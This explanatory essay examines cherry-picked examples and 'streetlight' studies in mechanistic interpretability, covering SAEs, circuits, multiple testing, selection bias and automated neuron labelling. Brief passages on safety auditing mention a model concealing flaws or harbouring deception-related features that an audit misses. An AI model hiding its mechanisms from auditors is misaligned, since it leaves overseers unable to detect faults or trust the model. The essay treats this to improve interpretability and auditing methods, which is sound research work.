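# Cherry-picked examples and streetlight demonstrations in mechanistic interpretability

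## Cherry-picking, streetlight research and the methods they concern

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are right. People don't write the rules the network ends up following and can't read them directly from the weights. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the field's aim as a complete account of the computation, as explicit as pseudocode if possible. Other branches of interpretability have less ambitious aims. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs without examining the network's internal parts, attribution methods trace an output back to the parts of the input that contributed to it, and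 concept-based methods look inside the network for traces of an idea the researcher chose beforehand.

Much of the motive for mechanistic interpretability comes from AI safety. A model can pass every test its developers think of and still misbehave on an input they didn't try, and a reliable way of reading its internals might let them catch the fault anyway. Researchers in the field tend to argue for their methods by showing individual cases, such as one neuron with a striking picture of what activates it, or one behaviour with a diagram of the parts that produce it. Critics complain that researchers may show the cases that came out best (cherry-picking), or may work only on problems where a good outcome was likely from the start (streetlight interpretability). Following one result from start to finish makes it easier to see where either problem can arise.

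### How a typical result comes about

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it answers "Paris". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the capitals of France and Italy to explain one of the field's main techniques, and the same pair can illustrate the whole procedure.

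The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it. The model scores every candidate word, so a convenient measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". A second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", provides a contrast.

The next step is to search for units that respond. A unit is any internal part of the network that someone interprets. It may be a neuron, an attention head (a component that carries information from one word position to another) or a feature. At each layer, the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, the activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "France". They turned to directions because single neurons often make poor units. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of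 both cats and cars. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them along overlapping directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly right-angled directions grows exponentially with n.

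To recover these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where the d's are the directions in the dictionary, the f's are the strengths of the features on this particular input, and b is a constant. The dictionary usually holds many more directions than the layer has neurons. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the use of many features at once, so on any given text almost all the strengths are zero. The SAE supplies no names. A researcher reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and decides that it means "France".

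A unit can respond to France and still have no effect on the answer, so the researcher then intervenes. In ablation, the researcher removes the unit or overwrites it, for instance with zero or its average value, and measures the change in the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". In activation patching, the researcher copies the unit's activation from a run on the Italy prompt into a run on the France prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", the unit carries information about which country the sentence mentions. Patching is the more specific test, because ablation can reduce that lead merely by damaging the model.

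Finally, the researcher builds a circuit from the units that passed. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. The researcher then checks its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation reproduces what the network does on a stated measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" leads by 5 points in the whole network, by 0 when the researcher ablates everything, and by 4.5 when only the circuit remains. On one common measure, the faithfulness is (4.5 − 0) / (5 − 0), or 90 per cent. The researcher might then report in the published paper that one group of attention heads moves the identity of the country to the end of the sentence and that later units turn it into a capital.

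Every step of this process involved a choice: which behaviour to study, which prompts to use, which units to inspect, what to overwrite them with, how much faithfulness was enough, and which of the many features to show in the paper. None of these choices is improper, and most are unavoidable, but the reader usually sees only the results.

### Choosing the result and choosing the problem

Cherry-picking means showing cases because they look good, without saying how many cases the researcher examined (the denominator) or how the rest looked. Six clear features look the same in a figure whether the researcher examined eight features or eight thousand. Bereska and Gavves compare the practice to publication bias and describe an unrealistic "highlight reel" of best-case performance. Cherry-picking doesn't require dishonesty. An author who wants to explain what a feature is will naturally choose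 the clearest one available, but this becomes a problem when the author also uses that example as evidence that the method works.

Streetlight interpretability means studying tasks or models because they are easy to interpret, then treating the result as evidence about harder ones. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

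A model's recall of capital cities is easy to study because the answer is a single word, everyone agrees on what it should be, and swapping one country for another gives a matched contrast. A researcher who wants to know how a model decides whether to flatter a user, or how it weighs two legal arguments, has none of these advantages. A faithful circuit for capitals is a real finding about capitals, and the streetlight error is to generalize from it to behaviors like flattery.

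Cherry-picking means choosing which results to show after seeing them, while streetlight research means choosing a problem because it is easy to study, often before there are any results. Researchers can correct cherry-picking by reporting how many examples they examined and showing a random sample of the rest. This doesn't fix a streetlight study, because researchers can report every result and still learn nothing about the harder problem they care about. The two can also combine, as when researchers try several easy tasks and publish only the one that gave the cleanest circuit.

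The streetlight joke is a little unfair to researchers. The drunk knows where he dropped his keys, but someone who studies a small network often does not know whether large ones work the same way. Researchers also have to learn methods somewhere, and easy problems are a sensible place to start, provided that no one extends the conclusions to other problems without testing them there.

### How the complaint arose

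Räuker and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and judged cherry-picking to be common in that literature. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, developed this criticism in a series of twelve posts, which began on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (Casper, 2023). Halfway through the series, he made four criticisms of mechanistic interpretability as AI safety researchers practised it.

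Casper accused the field of cherry-picking its results. The showpiece images in one well-known paper looked clearer to him than typical images of the same kind, but he worried more about how researchers argued from their examples. A big network contains a huge number of possible groups of neurons, and some of them will look as if they belong together. If researchers pick out a few such groups, tell a story about each, and don't correct for how many they could have picked, they are presenting hypotheses as conclusions. Casper also expected cherry-picking to harm the field as a whole. When everyone shows best cases, researchers end up improving methods for those cases, but safety depends on a method's average or worst-case performance.

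Work on toy models and tasks was criticised because researchers studied small networks on simple problems without explaining why they had chosen those problems. A related criticism concerned human effort. Casper holds that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis about a mechanism. An expert can do this by hand on a toy problem because the mechanism is simple, so the toy problem hides how much the method depends on the expert. Casper concluded that the field should focus on automating hypothesis generation. One reader objected that full automation is too strict a requirement, and that it would be enough if human labour grew far more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. That seems a fair correction to Casper's remedy, though it does not answer his criticism of work in which people do everything by hand.

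The remaining criticism was that this research had produced few tools that an engineer would choose over the alternatives. Casper added a technical point that is relevant to the circuit for "Paris". Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a network can be made to perform a task just by deleting the weights that do not help with it. A search that keeps whatever supports the score may therefore find a small subnetwork that performs the task differently from the full network. High faithfulness on the chosen measure makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

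These charges are one critic's reading of a limited set of papers. He said that at least one charge applied to each paper, but not every charge applied to every paper. He tried once to avoid hand-picking his targets, in an earlier post about interpretability in general. He searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability", found four, and judged that none of them evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Four papers are a very small sample, and the verdicts were his own, but he stated his selection rule and reported all the results, as he was asking others to do.

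Casper also conceded that illustrative examples help readers build intuition, and he admitted to putting the rosiest possible example in the first figure of his own papers. He wanted exploratory work and toy models to continue, but to be labelled honestly and take up a smaller share of the field's effort. He thought the papers he criticised made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms. In his view, two of them were so thorough that they left little room for doubt: a study of curve detectors by Cammarata and colleagues, and a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network trained on arithmetic. But he disputed what such successes are evidence of. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in May 2023, he said that good proofs of concept existed but were more the exception than the rule. He also said that basic understanding could be very valuable, though only indirectly, and that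 nobody can be sure of its value until somebody applies it.

Later reviews adopted this criticism. Bereska and Gavves treat cherry-picked results and small toy models as one connected problem. They credit the name "streetlight interpretability" to Casper, whose original criticism referred more plainly to toy models and tasks, and they define it as examining AI systems only under "ideal conditions of maximal interpretability". In 2025, the review by Sharkey and colleagues gave the problem its own paragraph, next to its account of how researchers find circuits. The review's authorship is also important because it includes both Casper and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Nanda, whose work had been on Casper's list.

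Some defenders of the field hold a similar view. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers the sceptics but also urges his colleagues to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show how a method works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up on full reverse engineering and turned to proxy tasks that it can test on current models. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as an outsider's grievance, but it doesn't measure how far the cases in the papers differ from those left out.

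### "This can happen", "this usually happens", "this is useful"

Casper's charges are consistent with his concessions, despite appearances, because a compelling paper may be entirely right about one mechanism and still give no reason to trust its method on another.

One well-tested case is enough to support the most modest claim, that something can happen. If patching a single unit changes "Paris" to "Rome", and does so again on prompts that weren't used to find the unit, then a network can hold the identity of a country in one place. The new prompts are needed because someone who tries a thousand units will find a few that seem to work by luck. It hardly matters that the researcher chose the case for its clarity. Many discoveries in physics and biology also began with a proof of concept like this.

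A claim that something usually happens is a claim about a population, such as the features in an SAE or the behaviours of a model. Supporting it requires a denominator and a fair way of sampling cases, and no number of hand-picked examples can replace these. Cherry-picking therefore undermines such claims, as does streetlight research when the conclusion covers a wider population than the study. For example, if a method succeeds on 95 per cent of questions about capitals, its success rate on everything else is still unknown.

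To be called useful, a method has to help someone with a task they care about, and help more than a baseline, meaning a simpler or established method given the same task. Casper proposed three tests of usefulness: whether an interpretation lets people predict how the model will treat new inputs, control the model by editing its parts, or replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job.

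A method can be reliable without being useful, or the reverse. It might give a correct reading of nearly every unit in a network and still be of no use, because an engineer could learn the same things faster by running the model on a few hundred test inputs. Another method might succeed one time in ten and be well worth having, if its successes are easy to recognise and its failures do little harm. When authors write that a method "finds interpretable features", they could mean any of the three claims, and the evidence they need to give depends on which one they mean.

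## Why chosen examples say little about how often a method works

Suppose a paper on a new SAE shows ten features, each with a dozen passages that activate it strongly and share one obvious theme. Call such a feature clean. Elementary probability shows that these ten chosen examples are almost no evidence that most of the SAE's other features are clean too. A small random sample would have shown roughly how many are.

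### What ten good features tell a reader

A hypothetical SAE with 10,000 features might have 50 clean ones (0.5 per cent) if it is poor, or 8,000 (80 per cent) if it is good. An author who searches the whole dictionary for ten clean features will find them either way, so those ten examples don't show whether the SAE is good or poor.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by dividing its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Here both probabilities are practically 1, so the ratio is also practically 1 and the ten examples give no reason to prefer either hypothesis. They prove only that at least 0.1 per cent of the features are clean.

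Now suppose that the author draws 20 features at random, shows them all, and 16 turn out to be clean. If p is the share of clean features in the dictionary, the probability of this result is very nearly

C(20,16) × p¹⁶ × (1 − p)⁴

where C(20,16) = 4,845 is the number of ways to choose which 16 of the 20 are clean. For p = 0.8 this gives about 0.22, and for p = 0.005 it gives less than 10⁻³⁰. (The 0.22 is low only because 15 or 17 clean features would have been about as likely.) Nobody could go on believing that the SAE was poor.

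A random sample of twenty features gives only a rough estimate of how much of the dictionary is clean. If 60 per cent of it were clean, the probability of finding sixteen clean features in the sample would be about 0.035, only six times lower than if 80 per cent were clean. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent. Even with that wide range, the random sample is far more informative about the dictionary than the ten chosen examples, though it looks worse in a figure because four of its features are messy.

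The strength of ten clean features as evidence depends on how many features the author inspected. Suppose the SAE is poor. If she inspects 200 random features, her chance of finding at least ten clean ones is about one in ten million. The chance rises to about 0.54 if she inspects 2,000, and she is certain to find ten if she inspects all 10,000. Finding ten clean features is therefore strong evidence against the SAE being poor if she inspected 200, but not if the number inspected is unknown.

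Research on counterfactual explanations suggests that cherry-picking is hard to detect by examining the chosen examples. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed a model's decision, such as how much more income would have got a loan approved. There are usually many correct answers, so the provider can choose a flattering one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that such choices can look exactly like ordinary variation, even to an auditor with a good deal of access. Rerunning the stated procedure doesn't help much either, because it can't show that the provider followed it or left nothing out. The paper recommends constraining the choice in advance, as pre-registration does. Its result concerns a different technique, but the ten features pose the same difficulty, because all of them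 are real and the missing information is about features that the reader never sees.

### Testing many candidates at once

Replacing the author's eye with a statistical test helps only if she counts her tests. A test at the 5 per cent level lets through 5 per cent of the candidates that have no effect at all. If someone runs m independent tests at level a, and no candidate has an effect, then

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

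GPT-2 Small, an old language model that researchers in this field still use heavily, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose a researcher tests every head for a role in some behaviour, using a 5% significance level, and none actually has one. She should expect about 7 heads to pass by chance, and if the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 0.9994. Seven heads are enough to draw a circuit diagram, and someone who is good at thinking of mechanisms will be able to propose an explanation for each.

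The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of heads in the same network on the same prompts are not. If the tests always gave the same result, the chance of any false positive would be only 5 per cent, but whenever one head passed by chance, all 144 would. The expected number of false positives is about 7 either way, because expected values add up whether or not the tests are independent.

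The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each head must then pass at a level of about 0.00035, and the chance of one or more false positives is at most 5 per cent, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists this correction as one option for researchers who scan many components or circuits and pick the best-looking one, because the usual confidence intervals are too optimistic after such a choice.

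Correcting for the number of candidates increases the test runs needed per candidate only logarithmically. Under a simple bound that Asiaee uses, estimating an average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) to within ε, with error probability δ, takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. For a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, one component takes 738 runs. To have the same confidence in all 144 heads together takes 1,732 runs per head, and for 10,000 features it takes 2,580 runs per feature.

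Bonferroni's correction discards weak but real effects. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this approach to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It tested whether the 512 most active of 32,768 features were connected with whether a film review was positive or negative. It compared each feature with an artificial decoy that had the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the reviews. A feature counted as a discovery if it was more useful than its decoy for predicting the label, by a margin chosen to keep the false discovery rate at 10 per cent. Of the 512 features, 129 passed.

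Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlation. A feature can fail the test because the sample was too small or because another feature carried the same information. The guarantee also depends on how well a bell curve describes SAE activations, which are mostly zero. Still, readers of this study learn how many features he tested and roughly how many of the 129 to distrust (about 13), which they could not learn from a selection of sentiment features.

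Other sciences learned this from embarrassing results. The most famous is a 2009 study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon, which inspired the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, the statisticians Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) observe that many findings in mechanistic interpretability rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, and they call for multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. A researcher who browses features until she finds one that makes a good story is also running many tests. She doesn't know the error rate of her own judgement and usually has no record of how many features she passed over, so no one can correct for the multiple tests afterwards.

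### Why the best result shrinks on fresh data

Selection also distorts the scores of units that have a real effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher scores 1,000 features from 0 to 1 on how well a written description predicts when each one is active. The true scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She tests each feature on only a few passages, so chance adds an error that also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The observed scores are more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

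The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning feature should therefore have an observed score of about 0.4 + 3.24 × 0.14, or 0.86. To find out how much of this is luck, divide the variance of the true scores by the variance of the observed ones:

r = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5

Only half of the top-scoring feature's lead over the average is likely to be real. Its expected true score is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.86 − 0.4) = 0.63, which is about what it should score on fresh passages. It scored highest partly because it was good and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. It probably isn't the best feature in the set, because the best true score among 1,000 such features would be about 0.72.

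Showing the ten highest-scoring features instead of one barely helps, because their average score would still fall from about 0.78 to 0.59 on the retest. Using more data per feature helps more. With four times as many passages, the error halves and the top feature's score falls only from about 0.76 to 0.69.

There is also a way to correct the score without new data. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) starts from the observation that the largest few of many estimates are likely to overestimate their true values substantially. If z is an observed score, σ the standard deviation of the error, and f(z) the density of all the observed scores, Tweedie's formula estimates the true score as

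z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

Far out in the upper tail, scores quickly become rarer as they increase, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the winner's score. In the example, it gives 0.63 again. But f describes the scores of all 1,000 features, so a reader who has only the winner's score can't use the formula.

Geneticists call this effect the winner's curse. They often test close to a million genetic variants for a link with a disease, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* notes that a variant's estimated effect tends to be smaller in a replication than in the study that discovered it. The bias should be worst for the highest-ranked variants, which are also the ones people remember. The usual fix is to select variants on one part of the data and measure their effects on another, and *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis* describes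 a version that repeats the split many times. For an SAE, this would mean picking features on one set of texts and reporting their scores on another, which is easy when text is plentiful.

Candidates can also score so closely that their ranking means little. Asiaee compared five circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must work out who receives a drink in a sentence about Mary and John. On average, the circuits restored between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the behaviour. After 2,000 tests, his simple bound left an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way, roughly five times the gap between the best circuit and the worst. A sharper method cut this to about half a point. The five averages alone would not show how large the uncertainty was.

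Testing on new data can show that a result was luck, but it may not expose an error that recurs in the new data. For example, a plausible way to choose important features is to ablate each one and keep those whose removal does the most damage. In some models, though, a few enormous activations dominate all the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that choosing by damage in these models often selects features that do little more than reconstruct this dominant component. Such features also tend to depend on the seed, the random starting point for training the SAE. A feature like this could do just as much damage on new text and still be missing from a second SAE trained on the same network. The retest has to vary whatever might have produced the result, which here means training the SAE again with a different seed.

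### What zero failures rule out

Even if someone draws 50 features at random and finds no errors in their descriptions, many of the other descriptions could still be wrong. If a share p of all descriptions were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. This stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 5.8 per cent, so we can't rule out any error rate below that at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In an SAE with 10,000 features, nearly 600 descriptions could be wrong.

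After n random cases without a failure, the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is about −np. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. To claim an error rate below one in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random checks without a failure.

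The upper bound is the largest rate consistent with the data, and it makes a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. It is better to combine the data with what is already known about similar cases.

The rule also depends on random sampling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a hypothetical team that examines 1,000 SAE features of a model after safety training, selected for their relevance to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is now safer, but it misses features that affect deception despite their harmless-looking descriptions. Looking where bad features are most expected is a sensible way to find them, but the 3/n bound doesn't cover features that had no chance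 of being drawn. Even if the team had drawn its 1,000 features at random from an SAE with a million and found no bad ones, 3,000 bad ones could remain.

Choosing features at random also does not replace choosing inputs at random. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a prompt, however carefully someone examines the model's internals on each one.

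### How showcases steer a field

These distortions mislead the readers of individual papers. Casper worried that cherry-picking also changes which methods researchers develop, which would make the distortions matter more. He based this worry on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The quality of a method's best examples may be a fair guide to the method as long as researchers aren't competing to produce the best examples.

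An invented comparison shows how the competition can go wrong. Two methods each describe 10,000 features, and each description gets a score for accuracy. The erratic method has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The steady method has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow bell curves, the comparison comes out like this:

| | Erratic method | Steady method |
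|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten best | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Average of all features | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score that 95 per cent of features exceed | 0.15 | 0.52 |

A change that makes a method's scores more variable can improve its best examples even if it lowers the average score. Readers who compare the figures in two papers will then prefer the more erratic method, and the next researcher will build on it. This can happen without anyone cheating, as long as reviewers and readers reward the most striking figures.

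Someone who audits a model for safety can't choose convenient examples. If the model conceals something, the auditor needs a method that works on whichever relevant features training happened to produce. The method's average score is a rough estimate of the chance that it will work. If an adversary can influence where the flaw lies, or if training tends to push flaws to where the method is weak, the method's low scores matter more than its average.

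Casper also inferred from the same law that when researchers judge explanations by whether they feel right, they favour methods that explain mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp at once, though dangerous mechanisms may be more complex.

It is uncertain how strongly this pressure has shaped the field. Researchers also compare SAEs on numerical scores over many features, which a few good examples do little to raise. A method that rarely succeeds can still be useful, because an auditor who finds one unmistakable flaw has done her job even if the method failed on everything else. But then the method's best cases have to be flaws that matter, and a set of attractive features is no evidence that they are.

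### When one example is enough

A single chosen example can still show that something is possible, as long as it holds up on fresh data. If somebody claims that no language model stores a given kind of information in a single direction, one such counterexample refutes the claim, however long it took to find.

One counterexample can refute a general claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a circuit which reproduces a behaviour on the test prompts may still miss edge cases or backup routes through the network. One ordinary prompt on which the network succeeds and the circuit fails refutes the claim that the circuit accounts for the behaviour completely, but not the weaker claim that it usually works. Critics can cherry-pick too, and ten hand-picked features, whether garbled or clean, are weak evidence of how many of an SAE's features are interpretable.

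Counterexamples are valuable, so it makes sense to look for them where they are likely to be, but averaging the results of such a search gives a misleading failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit fails on 20 per cent of prompts that contain a negation and on no others, and that 10 per cent of all prompts contain one. Its true failure rate is 2 per cent. A researcher who suspects that negations cause failures draws half her prompts from the whole population and half from those with a negation. About 55 per cent of her prompts then contain a negation, and she sees a failure rate of about 11 per cent. She finds failures more than five times as fast, but her failure rate is too high for the whole population because she oversampled negations.

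Asiaee weights each result by how common that kind of test is in the real population, divided by how often the researcher drew it. Each prompt with a negation gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, which brings the 11 per cent back to 2 per cent. Some draws must always come from the whole population to keep the weights within bounds, and the researcher has to know the probability of each draw. The method isn't always worth using. On a compressed image classifier that already agreed closely with the original, it raised the number of tests needed to certify 90 per cent agreement from 64 to 131.

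## Choosing which inputs and which features to show

The calculations about clean features rest on the assumption that a researcher can tell whether a feature is clean. She usually decides by reading a short list of the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. A published figure therefore depends on both which inputs she reads to interpret a feature and which of the interpreted features she puts in the paper.

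### Reading a unit from its strongest examples

To label a unit, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the network, records how strongly the unit responds to each passage, and sorts the passages by strength. She reads the first ten or twenty (the top-activating examples) and names whatever they have in common. Starting at the top makes sense because most units don't respond to most text, so a random handful of passages would usually include none that activate the unit.

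An imaginary feature shows what she can miss. The collection has 100,000 passages, 2,000 of them about France, and the feature behaves like this:

| Strength of the feature | Passages | Of these, about France |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 | 250 | 175 |
| 1 | 700 | 140 |
| 0 (silent) | 99,000 | 1,636 |

At least nineteen of the top twenty passages are about France, so she labels the feature "France". We can test the label by using it to predict that the feature will be active on every passage about France and on no others. The feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 364 are about France, so the label's recall is 36 per cent, and the other 636 are missed cases. There are 2,000 passages about France, and the feature is active on 364 of them, so the label's precision is 18 per cent, and the other 1,636 are false alarms.

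The researcher sees neither problem in her list. The missed cases are further down, past the point where she stopped reading. The false alarms would never appear in a list of activating passages, because the feature doesn't activate on them.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, illustrates both errors with a feature that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every activation, but low precision because it also covers phrases like "stop the car", where the feature is inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "won't stop". If "don't stop" is much more common than "won't stop" in the collection, even a careful reader could easily choose the narrow label after seeing the top ten examples.

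How much the weak activations matter depends on how they affect the network's output. If each activation's effect is proportional to its strength, passages about France account for 60 per cent of the imaginary feature's total effect, and "France" is a fair first description. The feature would still be a poor detector for an auditor who wants to know when a text mentions France, because it would miss more than four out of five such texts.

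### The same neuron on different texts

The sentences that most activate a neuron also depend on which collection of text is searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each collection suggested a convincing label for the neuron, so a researcher who used only one would have had no reason to doubt that label.

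Neuron 221 could itself be cherry-picked, so the team also surveyed 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions in the activation space, and 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Both people found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

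The 14 per cent suggests that the judges weren't imagining most of what they saw, though they disagreed about another 38 per cent of the random sets. The 82 per cent is more awkward. Nobody has a reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random, yet such directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. A theme shared by ten top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent the theme. (SAEs raise a similar doubt, since they can produce features with plausible labels even on networks with random weights.)

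Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction often come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten from another collection come from a different neighbourhood and can share a different trait. A trait shared by the top ten is therefore not enough to establish what the direction represents.

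Some directions did keep a meaning. The team sorted each collection into five equal groups by how strongly a neuron responded, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs should show such a trend in a single collection. In fact, 23 to 30 per cent did. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than would show it in all four by chance. The words that most often showed the trend were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

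These results come from a small sample of neurons in an old network, and SAE features may well be more consistent. Testing that requires only a second collection of text. A label that still fits the second collection is more credible than one backed by twice as many examples from the first.

### Pictures made to order

Researchers who study image networks can compute a picture from scratch instead of relying on a collection. In feature visualisation, a program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Without constraints, this process produces noisy pictures, so researchers add some to make the results look more natural. Chris Olah and colleagues popularised one version in a 2017 paper, and Casper's complaint was about that paper's showpiece images.

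Casper took his typical images from OpenAI Microscope, an online library of visualisations, and judged them typical from his own experience. His comparison is flawed because those images came from a deep layer of a network called Inception-v4, while Olah's group studied the older Inception V1, so the network or the layer may partly explain the difference. His point about how much the viewer contributes is better supported. The paper described one visualisation as showing car bonnets, but he saw something more like pool tables.

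In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well computed feature visualizations and ordinary photographs help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw some reference images that activated one unit of Inception V1 very strongly and some that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with the computed images and 92 per cent with the photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking.

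The computed images were informative, but the photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, were more so. Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that the two work best together. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, a computed image might show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Casper accepted this argument when a reader raised it, but said he would still have liked more testing on tasks.

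Borowski and colleagues also tested cherry-picking directly by comparing units that Olah's group had singled out as especially interpretable with units chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of reference image. The team concluded that hand-picking was a minor problem in this case, which is evidence against Casper's charge.

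Ten participants, however, are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The test was also easy by design: the new photographs came from opposite extremes of each unit's activation range, because the team wanted to measure the best possible performance. A vague picture may be enough to tell a photograph that strongly activates a unit from one that barely does, but not enough to rank two photographs from the middle of that range. Random visualisations could therefore be as unclear as Casper found them and still be nearly as useful on this task. Participants' ratings of how intuitive the computed images seemed varied greatly.

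### Labels that a model writes and marks

Reading examples by hand is impractical for large networks. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to read examples for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the method works.

In the explaining step, GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron is strongly active, together with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description. In the simulation step, a model that receives only the description and some text predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

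A stricter score depends on what the neuron does to the output. The researcher overwrites the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the network's predictions shift. If S is that shift, and M is the shift when she overwrites the neuron with its average value instead, the score is

1 − S/M

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. This score takes much more computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

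The correlation depends heavily on which text the simulator gets. Random text is the fairest choice, but a neuron is rarely active on it, so a small sample may contain almost nothing to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix random passages with top-activating ones. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the scores were generally low, but the top-and-random ones were more encouraging.

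The two can differ widely, as the imaginary France feature shows. If the simulator predicts 1 for every passage about France and 0 for every other passage, the correlation with the feature's strength over all 100,000 passages is only about 0.3. If the sample is instead five top passages, all about France, and five random ones, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of the random five is about France and that the feature is inactive on all of them, and the correlation is then 1. The correlation over all the passages measures how well "France" accounts for the feature's behaviour on ordinary text, while the correlation over the ten measures only whether the label separates the feature's strongest passages from the rest.

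OpenAI's announcement of the method reported that, out of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. A gallery of only the high-scoring neurons would have made the method look much more successful.

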